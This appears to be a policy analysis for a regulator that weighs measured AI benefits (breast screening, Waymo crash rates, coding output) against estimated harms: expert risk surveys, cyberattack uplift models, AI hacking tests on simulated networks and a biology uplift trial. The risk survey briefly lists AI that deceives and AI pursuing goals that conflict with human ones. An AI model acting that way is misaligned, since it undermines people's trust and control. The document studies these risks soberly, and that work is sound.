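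Other results from the trial are firmer. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and the false-positive rate was about 1.5% in both groups. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%).

The benefit of those extra diagnoses to the women is less clear. If all 76 cancers would otherwise have surfaced between screenings, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had about 11 fewer. Some of this gap of about 65 may be due to chance, because one group may have had more cancers to begin with. The rest would be cancers that would have been found at the next screening or would never have caused trouble. Finding a dangerous tumour a year or two early can save a life, while treating a harmless one exposes a woman to surgery and drugs without benefit. The sensitivity figures do not distinguish between these cases, because a harmless tumour found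 at screening also counts as a success.

The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra tumours were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer. That may be true, but the trial did not show an improvement in that rate. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of harmless tumours.

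For the regulator, the best-established benefit is therefore the time radiologists save. Its value depends on how hospitals use it, and is probably greatest where a shortage of radiologists delays screening. Science Media Centre Spain quotes Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, as saying that the trial covered one country, one AI system and radiologists with moderate to high experience, and did not assess whether the system was worth its cost.

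Using AI may also change what would happen without it. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after study, so the drop may have other causes. But if using AI makes doctors less skilled, AI will look better each year in comparisons with unaided doctors, even if the software stays the same.

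### Waymo's safety record

Nobody has randomly assigned trips to human-driven and driverless cars, so the evidence on driverless cars comes from matched comparisons. The largest is by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes.

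These two figures are enough to calculate the number of crashes. Before rounding, the reduction is 94.8%. If 55 fewer crashes is a 94.8% reduction, the expected total was 55 ÷ 0.948, or about 58, so about three crashes happened. Waymo's rates for individual cities imply that two were in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix.

Three crashes is a small number to base a percentage on. If serious crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. For a count of three, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average is 0.6 to 8.8. Waymo's true rate of serious crashes could therefore be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times the observed rate.

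Even so, 8.8 is far below 58. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. The data are strong evidence of a large improvement over the average driver, but we can't tell from them whether the fleet is seven times safer or 90 times safer.

Results for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about one time in seven. There are more data on crashes causing injuries of any severity. Waymo had about 180 of these, 82% fewer than the 1,020 expected for human drivers.

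### Choosing the human drivers

Waymo's benchmark comes from police crash records and government estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which are often dense and have more crashes. They could not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

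People also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, by a federal estimate, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. The analysts therefore raise the human injury-crash rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 per million miles, which increases Waymo's advantage from about 74% to 82%. They don't make this correction for serious crashes, so the comparison there probably understates Waymo's advantage.

Waymo's own staff do most of this work. They have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash lists and mileage. Still, no federal rule requires companies to report their mileage, so outside researchers have to rely on Waymo's mileage figures to calculate its crash rates. Researchers cannot make a similar comparison for companies that keep their mileage private.

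*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US car insurers. The researchers read the crash descriptions that companies had filed with the government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

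The estimates agree on injuries but use very different benchmarks. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives extra weight to dense neighbourhoods, which presumably explains much of the gap, though the periods also differ. Waymo's method also counts more of Waymo's own crashes, so the estimated reductions for the city are closer, at 76% and 90%. A regulator can be fairly confident that the reduction is large but should put little weight on the exact percentage.

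Part of the advantage arises because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure. This is a benefit only if the empty cars replace occupied ones rather than add traffic. Empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the result, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

### Deaths

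Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion piece in favour of robotaxis, counts two fatal crashes in the first 220 million miles. In one, another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo from behind and set off a multi-car collision. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a different vehicle then struck the motorcyclist.

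In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about five per 220 million miles. Waymo's count of two is lower, but the 95% interval for that count runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could be a small fraction of the human rate or almost 50% above it. The human benchmark is also inexact because its mix of cities and years differs from Waymo's.

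Waymo's other evidence on deaths is a projection. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This result makes a reduction in deaths plausible, and the large fall in serious injuries makes it more plausible, but neither finding measures actual deaths.

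### The critics' case

The most prominent recent criticism turned out to rest on bad data. In July 2026 the advocacy group Open Plans and researchers at Hunter College reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. They later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*

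City Journal had already pointed out that New York was probably counting only the very worst injuries as serious. Of the 16 fatal or serious crashes in the city's figures for professional drivers, 15 were fatal, and fatal crashes rarely outnumber serious-injury crashes by that much. For crashes causing injuries of any severity, the researchers had found rates of 0.71 per million miles for Waymo and 2.15 for the professional drivers.

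The current version of Open Plans' report *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* calls Waymo's record encouraging but calls for data from more miles in more conditions. It also argues for comparing Waymo with professional drivers rather than with all drivers. This objection still holds after the retraction. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, while a robotaxi passenger might otherwise have hired a sober professional.

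The safety benefit of a robotaxi trip depends on how the passenger would otherwise have traveled. If each robotaxi mile replaces a mile of average human driving, injury crashes fall by 82%. They still fall if empty journeys mean that robotaxis drive two or three miles for each human mile they replace, and would rise only if robotaxis drove more than about five and a half. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken the subway, the trip replaces no human driving, and any crash adds to the total. In a city with good public transport, the benefit could therefore be much smaller than Waymo's comparison suggests.

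### Recorded failures

The best-known Waymo injury of 2026 happened on 23 January, when a car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

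Waymo's counterfactual for this single crash depends on where the comparison starts. Its model puts a human driver "in this same situation", with the child already running into the road, but a careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might have approached more slowly. Federal investigators are looking at how the cars should behave near schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

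School buses have been a more persistent problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Violations continued after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

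On 9 November 2026 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the December fix was adequate, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had improved the software and received no citations since March.

Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin that morning. Without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter, nobody can tell which pass them more often.

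Two more recalls followed in 2026. The first covered 3,791 cars that might drive into standing water on faster roads (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads*, 2026). The second covered nearly 3,900 cars, after cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in more than a dozen incidents (Geo News, *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue*, 2026).

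None of this offsets the 55 serious crashes avoided, since Waymo's total already includes its cars' crashes on surface streets. But the total leaves out freeways and dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a school bus without hitting anyone. A software fault can also affect thousands of cars at once, so the record so far might miss a rare failure that affects many cars on the same day.

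Restricting the cars would also cause harm. Waymo (2026) estimates that its fleet, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, avoids one serious crash every eight days. By that estimate, suspending the fleet for a month would lead to three or four more serious crashes if average human drivers covered the same miles. A regulator worried about school buses could instead suspend rides only during school pickup and drop-off hours, as school districts in Austin and Atlanta have asked Waymo to do, and keep the safety benefit for the rest of the day.

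### Coding and research

Claims about productivity can also mislead because the easiest things to count come early in the process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Measuring the benefit by coding activity could therefore overstate the gain in releases sixfold. Downloads did not rise to match the extra releases, so users may have gained even less.

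A bottleneck could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent on planning, review and testing (an invented split). If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours become 13 and the release takes 77 hours, so the team can produce 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, each release would still take 64 hours, and the team could produce only 56% more. Counting releases may also miss some benefits, such as larger updates or tools that a company uses only internally.

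*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But the developers knew that management wanted a higher number, and they could have raised it by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

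The main figure for scientists comes from *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), which surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, or about a sixth of a 40-hour week. This figure relies on each researcher's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing. Saving seven hours on reading and writing will produce few extra discoveries if the laboratory was already fully booked. The scientists still benefit in ways other than faster science if they spend the time on teaching or go home earlier.

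The screening trial and GPT-4's diagnoses follow a similar pattern.

| Use of AI | Early measure | Later measure | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Up to 180% more coding activity | 30% more releases | Downloads did not rise to match |
| Research | Nearly seven hours saved a week | Backlogs grew for more scientists than they shrank for | Extra discoveries unknown |
| Breast screening | 29% more cancers found | 12% fewer interval cancers, which may be chance | Effect on deaths unknown |
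| Diagnosis of written cases | GPT-4 alone scored 92% | Doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without | Effect on patients unknown |

Early measures do not always overstate the final benefit. Waymo's reduction is larger for serious injuries than for all injuries, though the figure for serious injuries is less certain. A regulator should still assume that the final benefit will be smaller than the early gain unless someone has measured it.

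### A checklist for claimed benefits

1. Ask what people would have done without the system. The alternative may be a professional driver, a train or an older version of the same software.
2. Find out whether the comparison comes from a trial, a matched group, users' opinions or a model.
3. Check how close the measured outcome is to something people value, such as survival, health or a product they use.
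4. Look for the number of events behind a percentage, and work out the confidence interval if nobody has published one.
5. If a study was designed to show that a system is no worse, don't accept it as proof that the system is better.
6. Find out who collected the data, including the denominator, and whether an outsider has repeated the analysis.
7. Check that the version, place and users in the study resemble those that the decision will affect.

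## Estimating harms that have no record yet

Waymo's three serious crashes were enough to put limits on its crash rate. There is no similar record for an AI-assisted pandemic, and we can infer little from its absence. The same Poisson calculation gives a 95% interval of 0 to 3.7 for a count of zero. No AI disaster has killed a million people in the four years since ChatGPT's release, so the record alone is compatible with any underlying rate from zero to nearly one such disaster a year.

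Researchers have two main ways to estimate harms that have no record yet. They can ask experts how likely and how bad each harm is, or break a harm into steps and estimate each step separately. Experimental results can then replace some of these guesses about steps.

### What 272 experts expect

In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. They gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. The form was prefilled with each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose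 decisions nobody can explain.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The levels covered ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. The levels for physical harm and financial loss were as follows.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
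| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because people who tested the survey thought $10 billion was too low. They left the level below it unchanged, which created a gap between the two amounts.

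The experts rated every risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues deliberately said little about these efforts, so each expert had to imagine what they would be.

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

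| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities: AI that can deceive, hack or design weapons, whether or not anyone intends harm | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks: people using AI to attack others | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics: developers or states racing to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
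| Power centralisation: a few groups gaining most of the power and wealth from AI | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information: AI unintentionally misleading people | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. It would be a mistake to combine these figures, because the risks overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

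Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The other 19 had at least a 5% chance.

The fall between the two scenarios is more useful to a regulator than the estimate for either one, because it is the closest the survey comes to measuring what action would achieve. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics and by about two-fifths for power centralisation. This may mean that slowing races between developers is easier than spreading out power. However, Saeri and colleagues point out that risks with higher initial estimates also had further to fall, and that experts may have been thinking of measures already under way. The survey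 did not cover the cost or effectiveness of any measure, so it ranks risks by danger alone.

### Problems with the ranking

The top five risks are nearly tied. Three share a mean of 3.49, and only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap. They show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, so they would be just as narrow if all the experts were wrong in the same direction.

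Ranking by the chance of catastrophe gives a different order. Competitive dynamics drops from joint first to below power centralisation. False information drops below at least two risks outside the top five: AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%).

The rankings differ because the mean treats every step on the scale as equal, while the harm at each level is many times greater than at the level below. For example, a risk with an even chance of being substantial or severe has a mean severity of 3.5, and so does a risk with a 75% chance of being substantial and a 25% chance of being catastrophic. Using the smallest financial loss at each level, the expected loss is about $50 million for the first risk and $25 billion for the second, or 500 times as much. A regulator that cares about expected harm should therefore give more weight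 to the chance of catastrophe than to the mean.

That chance depends on what the top level includes. At that level, a loss of $100 billion counts the same as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. At the bottom of the "substantial" and "severe" levels, the rate is $1 million per casualty. Compared with a deadly harm, a purely financial one can therefore reach the top level more easily than it can reach those two levels. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, also in the top level, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

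A catastrophe on this scale can also build up over several years. One expert who rated discrimination doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the losses below $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. Other experts may have pictured a sudden disaster when they rated the same level, and their answers went into the same average.

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts which three risks concerned them most, including risks outside their expertise. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Competitive dynamics and false information were not among the top five. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth, but only 20th by severity.

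The last of these matters to the regulator with four problems, because chatbots' replies to suicidal users would probably fall under overreliance and unsafe use. This problem belongs near the bottom of the list if ranked by severity, but in the top third if ranked by concern. The survey doesn't show which ranking is right. It also puts cyberattacks in the same category as autonomous, chemical and biological weapons.

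The safest conclusion from the ranking is that dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation form a leading group, though their order within it means little. All three are in the top five by mean severity and by concern, and each has at least an 18% chance of catastrophe.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also rated seven kinds of people and organisations from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. For nearly every risk, AI users and the wider public had a median vulnerability of 4 or 5. Developers mostly scored 3 or 4, since lawsuits and damaged reputations can hurt them. Companies that supply computing power and data scored 2 for most risks.

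The pattern for responsibility was nearly the reverse. Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did the group of governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI had a median of 2 or 3 for most. Experts agreed much more often about extreme cases than moderate ones, reaching a consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

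The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 economic sectors. They gave finance high scores for fraud and attacks on AI systems, and health care high scores for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance.

MIT's public summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that AI needs enforced rules. The reasoning is that a developer who slows down to improve safety bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit. This argument is reasonable, but the ratings are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The experts gave a single "responsibility" score that combined an obligation to act, the ability to act and a part in causing the harm, so a high score doesn't show that a regulator could do much about a risk.

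### Lower numbers from forecasting tournaments

Experts on a subject are not always good at predicting it. Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities from larger and more varied groups, which often include "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone is between 60 and 2,000 times as high.

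Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Karger et al., 2023), a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, while in the Delphi study it meant the loss of at least one million lives or $100 billion. The difference in death tolls would explain the entire gap if each tenfold increase in deaths made a disaster between 4 and 14 times less likely. That seems plausible, though there is no record to check it against.

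Other differences are harder to measure. An outcome with no deaths could count as catastrophic in the Delphi study, which should widen the gap further. But the tournament figures cover AI as a whole, while the 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks. The 2023 forecasts are also more than two years older than the Delphi answers, and AI advanced quickly in between.

The estimates also depend on who answered the survey. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Some of the experts they surveyed had volunteered, and people who volunteer to assess AI risks may be more worried than other experts.

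A closer comparison is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with such forecasts, to within a factor of ten. This agreement is loose, since a factor of ten is the difference between 21.5% and about 2%.

If the experts overestimated every risk by the same factor, their ranking by chance of catastrophe would still be correct. But the error would distort the regulator's comparison of cyberattacks with driverless cars, because the crash figures come from actual crashes. Taken literally, a 21% chance of losing $100 billion over five years is an expected loss of $4.2 billion a year worldwide. If the true chance is a tenth as high, it is $420 million a year.

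### Risk modelling in six steps

A single probability also hides the reasoning behind it. Two experts might both say 20%, one because she expects many clumsy attacks and the other because he expects a few brilliant ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-step method, adapted from industries such as nuclear power, that makes such differences explicit.

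1. **Choose the scenarios.** Each one combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, the researchers' categories allow 560 combinations. They keep a small set by removing implausible ones and favouring those that have happened before or in which AI would help the attacker most.
2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage of the attack.
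3. **Estimate the factors without AI.** Analysts use past attacks and statistics, and a specialist checks the results. To test this check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer. He objected to all three.
4. **Choose a measure of AI capability.** This is usually a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, which the analysts put in order of difficulty.
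5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts say what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could complete the tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. After discussing one another's answers, they estimate again.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer picks a value for each factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies them. It repeats this many times with different experts and values, which produces a range of expected annual losses.

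For an invented example, take criminal gangs that attack small firms in the regulator's country, lock their files and demand a ransom.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that the firm can't restore its files | 40% | 40% |
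| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$100 million** | **$324 million** |

Without AI, 10,000 attempts with a 2% chance of success lead to 200 successful attacks. With AI, 15,000 attempts with a 3.6% chance lead to 540, and the loss per attack also rises. None of these factors doubles, but the expected loss more than triples because the increases multiply. AI is responsible for the difference of $224 million.

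Errors also multiply, so if the estimates of the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, the chance of success and the damage were all double the true values, the answer would be 16 times too high. But errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. If each estimate is usually within a factor of two of the true value and the errors are independent, the answer will usually be within a factor of four.

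The factors are not fully independent in practice. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to work, a connection their model leaves out. They also warn that the model probably underestimates total harm where rare, very large losses account for most of it, and they advise modelling these losses separately. Choosing scenarios with precedents also makes an entirely new kind of attack less likely to be included.

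The method therefore works best for harms that resemble past ones, such as ransomware attacks that use better tools. Murray and colleagues think it could also cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI, but they make no such claim for diffuse harms such as disruption of the job market. The method would probably help little with power centralisation, one of the three leading risks in the Delphi study.

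### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

A companion paper by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of the nine, AI as of October 2025 increased the expected loss. The largest increase was for amateur phishing, because AI can write personalised emails and collect information about their recipients. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor consistently accounted for the increase.

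In two scenarios, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware against large firms, the expected loss was lower with AI than without it, partly because AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest of the drop looks like a flaw in the estimates. The ranges without AI included a small chance of very large losses, which raised the average, but the estimates with AI often left out that chance.

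Most of those estimates came from an AI model. The researchers approached 43 human experts, and nine of them worked on just one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Each expert had to give about 50 estimates per round for that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

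Where both groups estimated the same scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Once the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large with the humans' figures. The results for the other eight scenarios, which only the simulated experts estimated, may therefore be too low.

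Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts find out where they disagree. For example, the human experts differed far more about the number of attackers and the damage per attack than about the chances of success, so better data on the first two would help most.

### How 2026 dated the estimates

The AI in the companion paper could complete 55% of the tasks in one hacking benchmark and 12.5% of those in another. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and tracks how long a hacking task they can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*,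 and newer models have since exceeded that projection. Over the 14 months to December 2026, the length would have grown 3.4-fold at the slower pace and nearly eightfold at the faster one.

AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. An attack on one of them requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

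AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra had done so in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, down from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

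The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. By that standard, both the risk models and the Delphi ratings went out of date within about a year.

The test does not supply new numbers for the risk model, though, because it covers only some of the model's factors. A setup error let the AI models reach internal systems from the start, so the result is weak evidence about the chance of getting in from outside. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. The network was also small and had no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's point that a real attacker would also have to get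 past monitoring and safeguards.

The result is most relevant to the chance that an attack spreads through a network once inside. If that chance rose from 30% to 60% in the ransomware example, the expected loss would double to $648 million, even if nothing else changed. Low running costs might also increase the number of attempts.

Other tests suggest that the improvement is broad but has limits. The security company Irregular gives models realistic tasks that include finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on easy challenges of 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges, the rates were 17% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

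### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

In the fifth step of the method, experts guess how much AI helps an attacker. An uplift trial measures this by comparing people who are given AI with people who have only their usual tools.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The models ran without the filters that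 normally block dangerous biology questions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five people without AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

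The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect. It is better evidence against a very large one, because even at the top of the interval, only about one novice in six would have completed the tasks with AI.

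Other results favour AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, people with AI were also more likely to reach the step. An analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

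Participants' experiences during the study help explain the modest effect. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work.

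Most of these obstacles could shrink. The participants mainly used models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the seventh week. All of these models are now more than a year old. Later models may make fewer errors, and users may get better at questioning them. Software that controls laboratory equipment could also take over some of the manual work. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. But the trial may have been too easy in other respects, since it provided a stocked laboratory and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

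The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's account of AISI's research is more worrying. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes AI systems as helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. Both findings could be right if AI helps novices with single tasks, such as growing cells, but not yet enough for them to complete all the tasks.

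Neither finding applies easily to hacking. A novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand, whereas the models in AISI's test did everything themselves. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security. A trial in which people attack a defended test network with and without AI would be a better comparison for cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such trials take place, which would be a fair test of their method.

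### The regulator's entry for cyberattacks

Mengesha and colleagues could not calculate a rate of harm for AI-assisted attacks on financial firms. The regulator can still enter an estimate in that row of its comparison, as long as it treats ordinary attacks and disasters separately.

The regulator can use the ransomware model for ordinary attacks. With the invented figures, AI adds $224 million a year in harm at the capabilities of late 2025, and $548 million if models have since doubled the chance that an attack spreads through a network. Either figure could easily be four times too high or too low, and the regulator would need to add other kinds of attack, such as phishing. For a disaster, such as the attack on a payment system, it has little more than expert opinion. The Delphi figure of 21% is a poor substitute for the probability of that disaster because it covers the whole world and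 several kinds of weapon. The regulator should list the disaster separately, with the highest and lowest credible estimates.

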